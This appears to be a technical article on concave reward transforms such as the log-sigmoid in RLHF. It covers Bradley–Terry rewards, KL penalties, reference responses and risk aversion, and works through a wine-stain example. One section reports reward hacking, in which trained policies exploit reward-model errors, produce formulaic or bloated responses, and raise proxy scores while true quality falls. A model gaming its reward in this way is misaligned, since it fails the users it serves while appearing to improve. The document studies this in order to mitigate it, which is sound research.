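# Concave reward transforms in language-model training: risk aversion and priority for weak responses

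## Background: learned rewards, the KL penalty and reference responses

Developers usually finish training a language model with some form of reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, each response gets a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on human comparisons of responses. Before using the reward in training, developers can apply a concave transform, a curve that keeps rising but flattens as the reward increases. Training on the raw reward gives equal weight to improving a very good answer and improving a bad one by the same number of reward points. With a concave transform, improving the bad answer counts for more.

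Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. In a ruinous answer, the model recommends a hot wash and the tumble dryer, which will probably set the stain. In a sound answer, it recommends blotting, a cold rinse, a soak in detergent, and checking that the stain has gone before applying any heat. In a polished answer, it gives the same advice in a neater order and adds a tip for stains that have dried overnight. Suppose the reward model scores these answers 1, 4 and 7. Both improvements add three points, even though saving the shirt matters much more to the user than saving a little reading.

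### What a reward point means

Equal steps of this kind can arise because of how reward models learn. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the standard assumption about their choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

p(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

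Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap measures how reliably people would pick one response over another, not how much they gain by it. Nearly everyone prefers a sound answer to a ruinous one, and nearly everyone prefers a polished version of the sound answer to the original, if only because it has everything the original has and a bit more. Both reward gaps can be 3, although the first improvement is far more useful. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) base much of their case for a concave transform (the logarithm of the sigmoid of the reward minus a reference level) on this mismatch between Bradley–Terry rewards and usefulness in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*.

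The formula depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, which matters a good deal once the reward passes through a curve. Adding 5 points to every response to the wine question leaves every predicted choice unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an underdetermined constant: if r fits the comparisons, then r(x, y) + C(x) fits them equally well, for any C that depends only on the prompt x. This was a problem when the paper combined several reward models, because the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless if each model has its own zero. The paper therefore added a small term in training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each compared pair towards zero. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", do not have this undetermined constant.

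### The training objective and its solution

Let u(y) be whatever function of the reward the developer decides to train on; the usual choice is u = r. Averaged over prompts, training then tries to maximize

E[u(y)] − γ KL(π ‖ π₀).

In this expression π is the model being trained, called the policy, and π₀ is the starting model, normally one already trained on example responses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π₀. The KL coefficient γ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from π₀.

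Without that price the best policy is a strange one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the maximum of E[u] alone is a model that puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, and that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty the solution spreads out again:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(u(y)/γ).

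The proof starts from π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(u(y)/γ)/Z, where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(u(y)/γ) over all responses to the prompt. Taking logarithms gives u(y) = γ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + γ log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves γ log Z − γ KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π = π*. Korbak and his co-authors interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and exp(u/γ) as the evidence. In practice, a trained network only approximates π*.

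For any two responses to one prompt the constant Z drops out:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π₀(y)/π₀(y′)] × exp((u(y) − u(y′))/γ).

Everything that a transform does to the ideal solution, it does through this ratio. Take the sound and the ruinous answer, with rewards 4 and 1, and suppose the starting model gives them equally often and γ = 1. With the raw reward the odds become e³, about 20 to 1, so that 95 of every 100 draws from this pair are sound answers. Now train on the square root of the reward instead. The rewards become 2 and 1 and the ranking is the same, but the odds are only e to 1, or 73 in 100. An increasing transform therefore keeps the order of the responses and changes how strongly the model favours one over the other. It is the bend in the curve that does something new, since multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing γ by it. (Best-of-n sampling, which draws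 n responses and keeps the top scorer, is indifferent to all this as long as there is a single reward: the top scorer is the same under any increasing transform.)

The exponential also makes the solution sensitive to differences in reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that under strong optimization even a small reward gap can shift a large amount of probability. For example, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to annotators choosing the better response only 62% of the time, but at γ = 0.1 it multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by e⁵, or about 148.

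### Reference responses and the centred reward

The undetermined constant is harmless for the raw reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same ideal policy, because the extra term cancels in the formula above.

A constant added to all of a prompt's rewards does not cancel once a concave transform is applied. In the square-root example, adding 5 points to both answers raises their rewards from 1 and 4 to 6 and 9. The rewards fit the comparison data exactly as well as before, but their square roots now differ by 0.55 instead of 1, and the share of sound answers falls from 73% to 63%. A developer who applies a concave transform therefore has to choose where each prompt's rewards lie on the curve, because comparisons alone cannot determine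 this.

The remedy that Wang and his co-authors chose is to measure each response against a reference response, meaning the response, or simply the level of reward, that counts as good enough for the prompt in question. The difference is the centred reward:

z = r(x, y) − r_ref(x).

The constant C(x) appears in both terms, so it cancels in z. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used a canned refusal as the reference, such as "I can't answer that". No canned reply would work for helpfulness, so they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the rewards for the starting model's own responses to the prompt. If the sound answer is the reference for the wine question, the three answers have z = −3, 0 and 3.

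After centring, the Bradley–Terry formula gives σ(z) as the probability that a response beats the reference. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this probability directly as the training signal. The three answers beat the reference with probability 5%, 50% and 95%.

### What one training step does

Training approaches the ideal policy by many small updates. The simplest version is the policy-gradient step, which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, set out for language models with the whole response as a single action. The model samples several responses to a prompt, and each gets its (transformed) reward, less a charge of γ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) that accounts for the KL penalty. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each result. What remains is the advantage, and the update moves the model's parameters in the direction

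advantage × ∇ log π(y),

added up over the samples. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to its size.

The baseline can be the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. Suppose the model draws each of the three wine answers once, with rewards 1, 4 and 7, ignoring the KL penalty. The ruinous answer has a baseline of 5.5 and an advantage of −4.5. The sound answer has a baseline of 4 and an advantage of zero, so it contributes nothing to the update. The polished answer has an advantage of +4.5. Subtracting a baseline only reduces noise in the update. It doesn't change the average direction, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so a push common to all of them averages out.

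Group normalization also divides the advantages of several responses to one prompt by their standard deviation, so that prompts with narrow and wide reward gaps produce updates of similar size. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the formula for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that does this.

Many experiments on reward transforms use a more elaborate algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adds a learned estimate of future reward and clips large updates. The simple step is still a fair approximation of PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in their runs, and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning.

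### Reward hacking

A reward model only estimates how good a response is, so its score can rise without a real improvement in the response. This is called reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues saw assistant models overuse formulaic answer formats when tuned for helpfulness. Summarization models wrote summaries that were too short when tuned for factual accuracy and too wordy when tuned for summary quality.

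When Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on the raw reward with PPO, the reward kept rising while the quality of the responses collapsed. After one pass through the data, the trained model won 0.37% of its comparisons with the original model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with another language model as judge, and its responses had more than doubled in length.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators to measure reward hacking more cheaply. The paper trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, then trained the policy on the smaller models' scores. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

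How far a policy can safely move depends on how much comparison data the reward was learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the true gain that grows roughly with the square root of min{K, log M}, where K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed and M is the number of comparisons. In the simplest case of their bound, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by less than 40%. Their theory assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, which real responses rarely have, but the same square-root law closely fitted their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

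The KL penalty helps only indirectly, by keeping the policy near responses that the starting model would give. It does not correct the scores. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Fu and colleagues got a higher win rate when they raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. The two findings are compatible because a stronger penalty leaves the policy closer to its start after the same amount of training.

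### The floor, and comparison at matched KL

If a concave transform is meant to repair bad answers, evaluations should measure the quality of the worst outputs, using a low quantile or the share of outputs below some threshold. They should score outputs with something other than the reward model used in training, because reward hacking can raise that model's scores for the worst outputs without improving them.

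Comparing floors fairly is harder than it looks, as the wine example shows. Suppose the starting model gives the three answers equally often. With the raw centred rewards −3, 0 and 3 and γ = 1, the ideal policy gives the ruinous answer 0.24% of the time, the sound one 4.7% and the polished one 95%. A concave u that keeps the first two values but shrinks the step from 0 to 3 to a sixth of its size gives u = −3, 0 and 0.5. At the same γ, the ruinous answer now appears 1.8% of the time, nearly eight times as often, so the transform seems to have lowered the floor it was meant to raise.

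The second policy has moved much less, with a KL divergence of 0.36 against 0.89 for the first. Lowering γ to about 0.17 makes the divergences equal. The polished answer then has 94.7% of the probability, the sound one 5.3%, and the ruinous one less than one part in a hundred million. The sizes of these differences depend on three invented scores, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust any comparison at equal γ.

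A comparison at matched KL is between two trained models that have moved equally far from the starting model. Wang and colleagues compare the spread of rewards this way. To reach similar divergences on helpfulness, they had to use KL coefficients from about 0.02 to 0.14 for the transformed reward and 0.09 to 0.29 for the raw one.

Comparing models at matched KL also has limits. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different optimization methods, because reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, and because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. This is less of a concern when both models are trained with the same algorithm and differ only in u. But the divergence is an average over prompts, so two policies with the same average may have moved away from the reference on quite different prompts.

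## The log-sigmoid transform and the choice of reference

Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid transform, u(z) = log σ(z), by writing down what the trained model should produce and working back to the reward that would make this the ideal policy. Many other curves also rise and then flatten, and a developer could instead choose one because it looks right.

### From a definition of "good" to a reward

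The derivation represents the goodness of a response y to a prompt x as a variable G, which equals 1 if a judge would call the response good and 0 otherwise. Because judges differ, a developer can at best know the probability p(G = 1 | x, y).

The goal is to sample from the starting model's responses, conditional on their being good. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is

p(y | x, G = 1) ∝ π₀(y | x) p(G = 1 | x, y).

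In principle this needs no training at all. One could draw responses from the starting model, show each to a randomly chosen judge and keep the ones that the judge approves. To control how far the trained model moves, Wang and colleagues add an exponent:

π_target(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/γ).

If 1/γ is a whole number, this is the same filter with 1/γ judges, who decide independently and must all approve.

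The ideal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀ exp(u/γ). It matches the target when exp(u/γ) equals p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/γ), so u = log p(G = 1 | x, y). We could also add a constant to u for each prompt, since it cancels when the policy is normalized.

It remains to get this probability out of a reward model. If annotators labelled single responses as good or bad, the reward is already the log-odds of goodness, and u = log σ(r). For pairwise comparisons, Wang and colleagues call a response good if a judge would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model this happens with probability σ(z), so

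u(z) = log σ(z) = −ln(1 + e^(−z)).

This is their Theorem 1. The curve is close to z far below the reference and close to zero far above it. Its slope is 1 − σ(z), which is nearly 1 for a response that almost always loses to the reference, one half at the reference, and nearly 0 for a response that almost always wins. For the three wine answers, with the sound one as reference, u is −3.05, −0.69 and −0.05. Going from ruinous to sound therefore raises u by 2.36 and going from sound to polished raises it by 0.64, while each step raises the raw reward by 3.

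### Which premises are choices

The algebra is correct, so anyone who objects to the log-sigmoid has to object to a premise, and most of the premises are choices.

One might object that goodness comes in degrees. Suppose a fourth answer to the wine question gives the sound advice but is full of spelling mistakes. Nearly everyone would prefer the clean version, so the reward model might well score the misspelt answer 1, the same as the answer that ruins the shirt. Both then have z = −3 and the same transformed reward, although one of them saves the shirt. The log-sigmoid corrects the mismatch between Bradley–Terry rewards and usefulness above the reference, where it flattens, but not below it, where it is nearly straight and keeps the raw reward's units. A developer who had a graded measure of usefulness could train on it directly, and the derivation would then give no reason to take a logarithm.

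A developer could also keep the yes-or-no definition but replace the goal with maximizing the share of good responses, less the usual KL penalty. The objective is then the average of p(G = 1), so u = σ(z), the sigmoid transform. This goal distinguishes much less between bad responses than conditioning on goodness does. If one response beats the reference 1% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, then at γ = 1 conditioning on goodness multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 10. Maximizing the share of good responses multiplies them by only 1.01, because neither response adds much to the share.

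Korbak and colleagues point out that exponentiating a reward is the standard way to turn it into a distribution, but not the only way. For strictly binary requirements, such as never writing a swear word, they suggest a hard filter, which removes the offending texts and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Wang and colleagues' target is a soft version of this filter. The two would be identical if p(G = 1) were always exactly 0 or 1, because raising it to the power 1/γ would then change nothing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading and adds that developers seldom want to condition on anything that amounts to maximizing the reward without limit.

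The exponent, 1/γ, is perhaps the most consequential of the choices. The target is the starting model's distribution conditioned on goodness only when γ = 1. For smaller γ, it is conditioned on the unanimous approval of 1/γ independent judges. The helpfulness runs used coefficients of about 0.02 to 0.14, which correspond to roughly 50 to 7 judges. A response that beats the reference 95% of the time has only an 8% chance of being approved by all 50. *BOND* (2024) gives a similar reading of γ for best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N is the ideal policy when the reward is the logarithm of a response's quantile among the starting model's own responses and the KL coefficient is 1/(N − 1). A response then has to outscore N − 1 random rivals, whereas under the log-sigmoid target it has to beat one fixed reference according to all 1/γ judges.

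Dropping the Bradley–Terry model would change the transform less, because the logarithm comes from the goal and only the sigmoid comes from the model of annotators. If annotators' choice probabilities followed the normal cumulative distribution Φ instead, the same argument would give u = log Φ(z). Far below the reference, log Φ(z) is roughly −z²/2, while the log-sigmoid is roughly z, so the worst responses would be penalized much more heavily.

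### Two very good responses

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the reference with probability 0.99 and 0.999. Their log-odds are ln 99 ≈ 4.60 and ln 999 ≈ 6.91. At γ = 1, training on the raw reward therefore multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by e^2.31, or about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

If the reference is already good, few users would notice the difference between these two responses. Wang and colleagues also doubt that a reward model can reliably tell them apart. Figures collected by Korbak and colleagues give some support to that doubt. In two early RLHF projects, annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. These rates are averages over easy and hard pairs, so annotators may be nearly unanimous on some pairs. Still, telling a 1% rate of losing from a 0.1% rate by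 counting would take several hundred comparisons against the same reference, and a preference dataset rarely has more than a few for any one response. The reward model therefore has to extrapolate, and the raw reward turns the extrapolation into a tenfold preference.

### Setting the reference

Wang and colleagues want the reference to represent a good response that the model can achieve, at a reward level where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. When the reference for harmlessness is a canned refusal, a response that is already clearly more harmless than the refusal can gain little transformed reward from further improvement.

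To estimate the 85th percentile for helpfulness, they scored 64 of the starting model's responses to each prompt. They assumed that the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, and trained one network to predict its mean from the prompt and another to predict its standard deviation. For the 85th percentile, the reference is the predicted mean plus about 1.04 times the predicted standard deviation. The normality assumption looks fairly harmless. Even for a strongly skewed distribution like the exponential or its mirror image, this formula is off by at most a fifth of a standard deviation. Errors in the two networks' predictions could well matter more.

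The wine example shows what a badly placed reference does.

| Reference reward | Value of ruinous → sound | Value of sound → polished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ruinous answer) | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 4 (the sound answer) | 2.36 | 0.64 |
| 7 (the polished answer) | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| 10 (better than all three) | 3.00 | 2.95 |

With the reference at 10, all three answers lie on the straight part of the curve, and the transform only subtracts a constant from the raw reward. With the reference at 1, the ruinous answer counts as good enough. Saving the shirt still raises the transformed reward far more than polishing the prose does, but both increases are small. At γ = 1, the odds of the sound answer over the ruinous one rise by a factor of 1.9, compared with 10.5 when the reference is 4.

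For a single prompt, the developer could compensate for a low reference by lowering γ. But one γ normally serves all prompts, so the references have to be comparable across prompts. A constant reference can't achieve that, because the reward model's zero is arbitrary for each prompt. Suppose two prompts each have a worse and a better response 3 points apart, with rewards of 4 and 7 for the first prompt and −7 and −4 for the second. With a reference of 0 for both and γ = 1, the ideal policy raises the odds of the better response by a factor of 1.02 on the first prompt and 19.7 on the second. Which prompts improve would then depend on an accident of how the reward model was fitted. In Wang and colleagues' own test, a constant reference of zero did worse than the raw reward. Even if the reward model had a meaningful zero, prompts differ in difficulty, so a constant reference that is easy to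 reach on one prompt may be out of reach on another.

Using a percentile of the starting model's own rewards as the reference deals with both problems. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) goes further and replaces the reward with its quantile, the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. This removes the reward's scale as well as the arbitrary constant, and a developer can still apply a curve to the quantile. However, the quantile loses resolution at the top. If it comes from a sample of 64 responses, every response that outscores all 64 gets the same value, however much better it is.

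### Where the curve flattens in practice

The factor of 1.01 for the two very good responses holds at γ = 1, which is far above the coefficients that developers use. The ideal policy depends on u/γ. Far above the reference, ln(1 + e^(−z)) is close to e^(−z), so

u/γ ≈ −e^(−z)/γ = −exp(−(z − ln(1/γ))).

A smaller γ therefore moves the flat part of the curve to the right by ln(1/γ). Comparing a response at some z with an imaginary perfect one, for which u = 0, shows how much incentive remains there. At γ = 0.005 the curve flattens at z = 5.3, and the ideal policy favours the perfect response over one at that point by a factor of only 2.7. The factor is about 1,400 at z = 3.3 but 1.14 at z = 7.3, where little incentive remains.

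| γ | Flattening point, ln(1/γ) | Chance of beating the reference there | Factor favouring 0.999 over 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 91% | 1.09 |
| 0.02 | 3.9 | 98% | 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 5.3 | 99.5% | 6.1 |

The chance in the third column is exactly 1/(1 + γ), which the panel of judges helps explain. On a panel of 1/γ judges, about one would be expected to dissent from a response at the flattening point. Dissenters are common below that point, so a better response gains a lot by winning them over, whereas above it the panel is usually unanimous already.

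The reference marks the level at which the transform begins to bend, but the policy is still rewarded for improvements well beyond it. In the helpfulness runs, the flattening point was about 2.0 to 3.9 reward points above the estimated 85th percentile. Wang and colleagues needed a smaller KL coefficient γ for the transformed reward than for the raw one, because the policy's KL divergence stops growing once the reward saturates. Lowering γ to reach the same divergence then delays saturation.

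The transform's protection against reward hacking depends on γ. If the reward model's scores are meaningless above z = 3, a policy trained at γ = 1 has little incentive to go there, because the transform can multiply the odds of a response by at most 1.05 relative to one at z = 3. At γ = 0.005 the maximum is over 16,000. That is still tiny compared with the raw reward, which multiplies the odds by e^200 per point at the same γ, but it may well be enough for the policy to learn to exploit the errors. To make the incentive for higher scores end at a particular reward, a developer has to set the reference about ln(1/γ) below it, and move the reference whenever γ changes.

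The reference and the KL coefficient γ are interchangeable for responses well above the reference. Lowering the reference by one point multiplies u there by 1/e, which has the same effect as multiplying γ by e. On prompts that the starting model already handles well, the reference therefore acts as a separate KL coefficient for each prompt.

As γ approaches zero, the flattening point goes to infinity. Some recent methods for training on checkable tasks such as mathematics omit the KL penalty, as Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. The ideal policy is then degenerate. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that, without the penalty, every strictly increasing function of the win probability has the same optimum under the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, a concave transform can only change the route training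 takes or the point it has reached when the developer stops it.

### Logit, identity and log

Let q = σ(z) be the probability that a response beats the reference. Then the sigmoid transform is q, the log-sigmoid transform is log q, and the raw reward is logit q = log(q/(1 − q)) plus a constant that depends on the prompt.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, study a family of objectives of this kind. Each objective is the average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) minus a KL penalty, where Ψ is any non-decreasing function and y′ is an opponent drawn from a fixed distribution. If Ψ is the logit and the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(p(y beats y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over opponents makes the second term a constant, so the objective reduces to ordinary RLHF on the raw reward.

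One objection to the logit is that it rewards small gains near certainty as much as large gains in the middle. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the logit as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91. At the extreme, if one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is infinite and the ideal policy never gives the losing response. The KL penalty, which should keep the policy near its starting point, cannot prevent this however large its coefficient, so it has no effect where the comparisons look most decisive.

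Small samples make this worse. If the better response's true win probability is 0.8 and the dataset compares the pair three times, it wins all three about half the time, which makes the estimated probability 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that standard RLHF mostly avoids the problem because its reward model underfits such data and gives finite scores. Direct preference optimization lacks that protection because it trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

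They therefore recommend a bounded Ψ, and choose the identity, Ψ(q) = q. Suppose the first of two responses always beats the second, and the starting model and the opponents are both split evenly between them. Counting a tie as half a win, the first response has an average win rate of 3/4 and the second has 1/4. The ideal policy gives the first with probability σ(0.5/γ), which is 62% at γ = 1 and approaches the starting model's 50% as γ grows, so the penalty again holds the policy near the starting model. Their simulations agree with the theory, but they use only three or four possible actions and no language model, so they are weak evidence of how large the problem is in practice.

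Wang and colleagues describe their transform as, in part, a way to use this insight in ordinary RLHF. That is only partly right, because log q is bounded above but not below. A response that never beats the reference has u = −∞, so the optimal policy gives it zero probability however strong the KL penalty is. A trained reward model gives finite scores, so the penalty never fails completely. But if the model wrongly scores a decent response 10 points below the reference, nearly all of that error remains after the log-sigmoid transform.

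The exact relation between the functions is easy to see from the identity

logit q = log q + [−log(1 − q)].

The first term grows when a response stops losing to the reference, and the second grows when an already good response becomes more certain to win. The raw reward contains both terms, but the log-sigmoid transform keeps only the first. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) considers the second term as a possible reward in a different setting, where the probability comes from a discriminator, and finds that it is bounded below but not above. Of the four functions the paper compares, only the probability itself is bounded on both sides. The table gives the factor by which each function favours the better of two responses at γ = 1, first for two very good responses and then for two very bad ones.

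| Function | In terms of z | Range | 0.999 over 0.99 | 0.01 over 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit q | z | unbounded | 10 | 10 |
| log q | log σ(z) | below 0 | 1.01 | 10 |
| q | σ(z) | 0 to 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| −log(1 − q) | ln(1 + e^z) | above 0 | 10 | 1.01 |

For very good responses, log q and q are practically the same, and they differ only for responses that usually lose to the reference. The argument from indistinguishable good responses is therefore a reason to use either of them instead of the raw reward, but not a reason to prefer one to the other.

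*PowerOPD*, a 2026 paper on training one language model to imitate another, replaces the same unbounded logarithm with intermediate curves from the Box–Cox family, (q^α − 1)/α. This is the identity (less a constant) at α = 1 and tends to the logarithm as α approaches 0. Applied to q = σ(z), it has slope q^α(1 − q) in z and is concave only above z = ln α. With α = 0.1, it starts to flatten again below z = −2.3, and u can never fall below −10. Any bounded increasing transform must flatten at the bottom, because a steep slope over an endless range would take it past every bound. The choice of α is therefore a compromise between protecting the policy against wildly low scores and keeping a strong incentive to improve the very worst responses.

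If responses are compared with many opponents instead of one reference, the result can depend on which opponents are chosen. Fu and colleagues average the sigmoid over several reference responses, which estimates the reward for Ψ(q) = q from a sample of opponents. The choice of opponents makes no difference for the logit, but it does for the identity. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for the identity's optimum that explicitly includes the distribution of comparison responses. Choosing the opponents then plays the same role as choosing the reference. With the logarithm, the result also depends on whether we average before or after taking the logarithm. In the example with two responses, the average of log q for the loser is −∞, while the logarithm of its average win rate is log(1/4).

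Preference data can't determine which function is right. Zhang and Ranganath prove that any evaluation of a model consistent with both the preferences and how often each response occurs must be an average of h(q), where h can be any strictly increasing function. Developers therefore have to choose h based on what they want, including how people will use the trained model. *InfAlign* (2024) shows that the best transform depends on the starting model, the reward model and the procedure that produces the final answer. If that procedure draws k responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, the right transform can even be convex. Matrenok and colleagues derive the transform for this case in their paper on sharpening. Its slope at a reward r is kF(r)^(k − 1), where F(r) is the share of the trained policy's responses that score no higher than r. The slope rises with the reward because a bad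 response does no harm if a better one is among the k.

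## In what sense the transform is risk averse

Training on log σ(z) can be called risk averse because economists use a concave curve to describe a person who dislikes uncertain payoffs. The label fits the curve if we specify which gambles the curve penalizes, but it fits the trained model much less well, because most of the uncertainty in the model's output comes from its own sampling.

### Certainty equivalents and the Arrow–Pratt measure

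In expected utility theory, a person judges a random payoff X by the average of u(X), where u is the person's utility function. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) gives the example of a choice between a sure reward of 0 and a gamble that yields 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both options have an average reward of 0. Someone with a concave u prefers the sure reward, because falling from 0 to −1 lowers u more than rising from 0 to 1 raises it. Someone with a convex u prefers the gamble, and someone with a linear u is indifferent.

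The certainty equivalent of a gamble, u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), is the sure reward that is worth as much as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's mean minus its certainty equivalent. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines it as the most income a person would give up to avoid the risk.

To compare curves at a single point, we need a measure of how sharply each one bends. The second derivative alone won't do, because doubling u doubles u'' without changing any choice. Dividing by the slope solves this:

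A(z) = −u''(z)/u'(z).

This quantity, A, is called absolute risk aversion. For a small fair gamble, the risk premium is about half the variance times A. John Pratt presented the measure in "Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large" (1964), and Zeckhauser and Keeler credit him with showing that it measures risk aversion locally in "Another Type of Risk Aversion" (1970). Economists also credit Kenneth Arrow, so Kimball refers to the Arrow–Pratt theory in "Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large" (1989).

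Exponential utility has the same A everywhere. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) defines it as (1 − e^(−λz))/λ, which gives A = λ and a certainty equivalent of −(1/λ) log E[e^(−λX)]. A positive λ means risk aversion and a negative λ means risk seeking. As λ approaches 0, the certainty equivalent approaches the mean of X.

### Three gambles

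The log-sigmoid has slope u' = σ(−z) and second derivative u'' = −σ(z)σ(−z), so

A(z) = σ(z).

Absolute risk aversion therefore equals the probability that the output beats the reference. It is close to 0 for poor outputs, one half at the reference, and close to 1 for very good outputs, where the curve is nearly exponential utility with λ = 1.

Consider a fair gamble that adds or subtracts 2 reward points, placed far below the reference, at it and far above it.

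| Centre of the gamble | A at the centre | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium, in reward points | Loss of transformed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | −6.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.74 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| +6 | 0.998 | 4.68 | 1.32 | 0.007 |

Someone with this utility would give up 1.32 points of average reward to avoid the gamble among good outputs, and almost nothing to avoid the one among bad outputs. The good outputs are so far above the reference that extra reward adds almost no utility. Giving up 1.32 points there lowers utility very little, so the difference does not imply strong pressure for uniformity among good outputs.

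The last column measures the same gambles in transformed reward, which the training objective combines with the KL penalty. The loss is the same at −6 and +6 because u'' has the same value at z and −z. At γ = 0.1, removing the gamble would justify at most 0.07 of extra KL divergence at either value, compared with 4.3 at the reference.

The log-sigmoid is strongly risk averse for gambles that straddle the reference. A 50–50 chance of −6 or +6 has a mean of 0 but a certainty equivalent of −2.95. The transform heavily penalizes a mixture of terrible and excellent outputs, but it hardly distinguishes a uniformly terrible set from one with the same mean that varies between bad and worse.

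The pattern above assumes that the gamble is fair in reward points, which measure the log-odds of winning a comparison. It reverses if the gamble is instead fair in q, the probability of beating the reference. The transform is then ln q, whose absolute risk aversion is 1/q, so risk aversion is highest for the worst outputs. For example, a response with an equal chance of having q = 0.001 or q = 0.019 averages 0.01 but is valued the same as a response with a certain q of 0.0044. A gamble of the same size around 0.99 is valued almost the same as a certain 0.99.

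Economists usually assume that absolute risk aversion falls as people get richer. For example, a millionaire minds a $100 bet less than someone with $200 in the bank. The log-sigmoid fits this assumption if we treat win probability as wealth, but if we treat reward points as wealth, its absolute risk aversion rises as wealth grows.

### Capping the top and penalizing the bottom

The next table gives the absolute risk aversion of several curves and the risk premium of the same three gambles under each curve. A negative premium means that someone with that utility would prefer the gamble to receiving its expected value for certain.

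| Transform | A(z) | Premium at −6 | At 0 | At +6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid, log σ(z) | σ(z) | 0.007 | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Sigmoid, σ(z) | 2σ(z) − 1 | −1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |
| Convex, ln(1 + e^z) | −σ(−z) | −1.32 | −0.74 | −0.007 |
| Exponential, −e^(−λz), with λ = 1 | λ | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| z − a·e^(−bz), with a = b = 1 | falls from b to 0 | 1.32 | 1.01 | 0.007 |
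| Hard cap, min(z, 0) | 0 below the cap | 0 | 1 | undefined |

The last entry has no value because every sure reward above the cap is worth the same.

The sigmoid is risk seeking below the reference and risk averse above it. In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) use it to train image generators, as an approximation to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. They also test the convex curve in the table, which they call risk-seeking, and they call any concave utility "loss-averse". That last term can mislead, because loss aversion usually means that a loss weighs more than an equal gain, and a curve can have that property without being concave throughout. The sigmoid weighs equal gains and losses around the reference equally, so it has prospect theory's S-shape but not its loss aversion.

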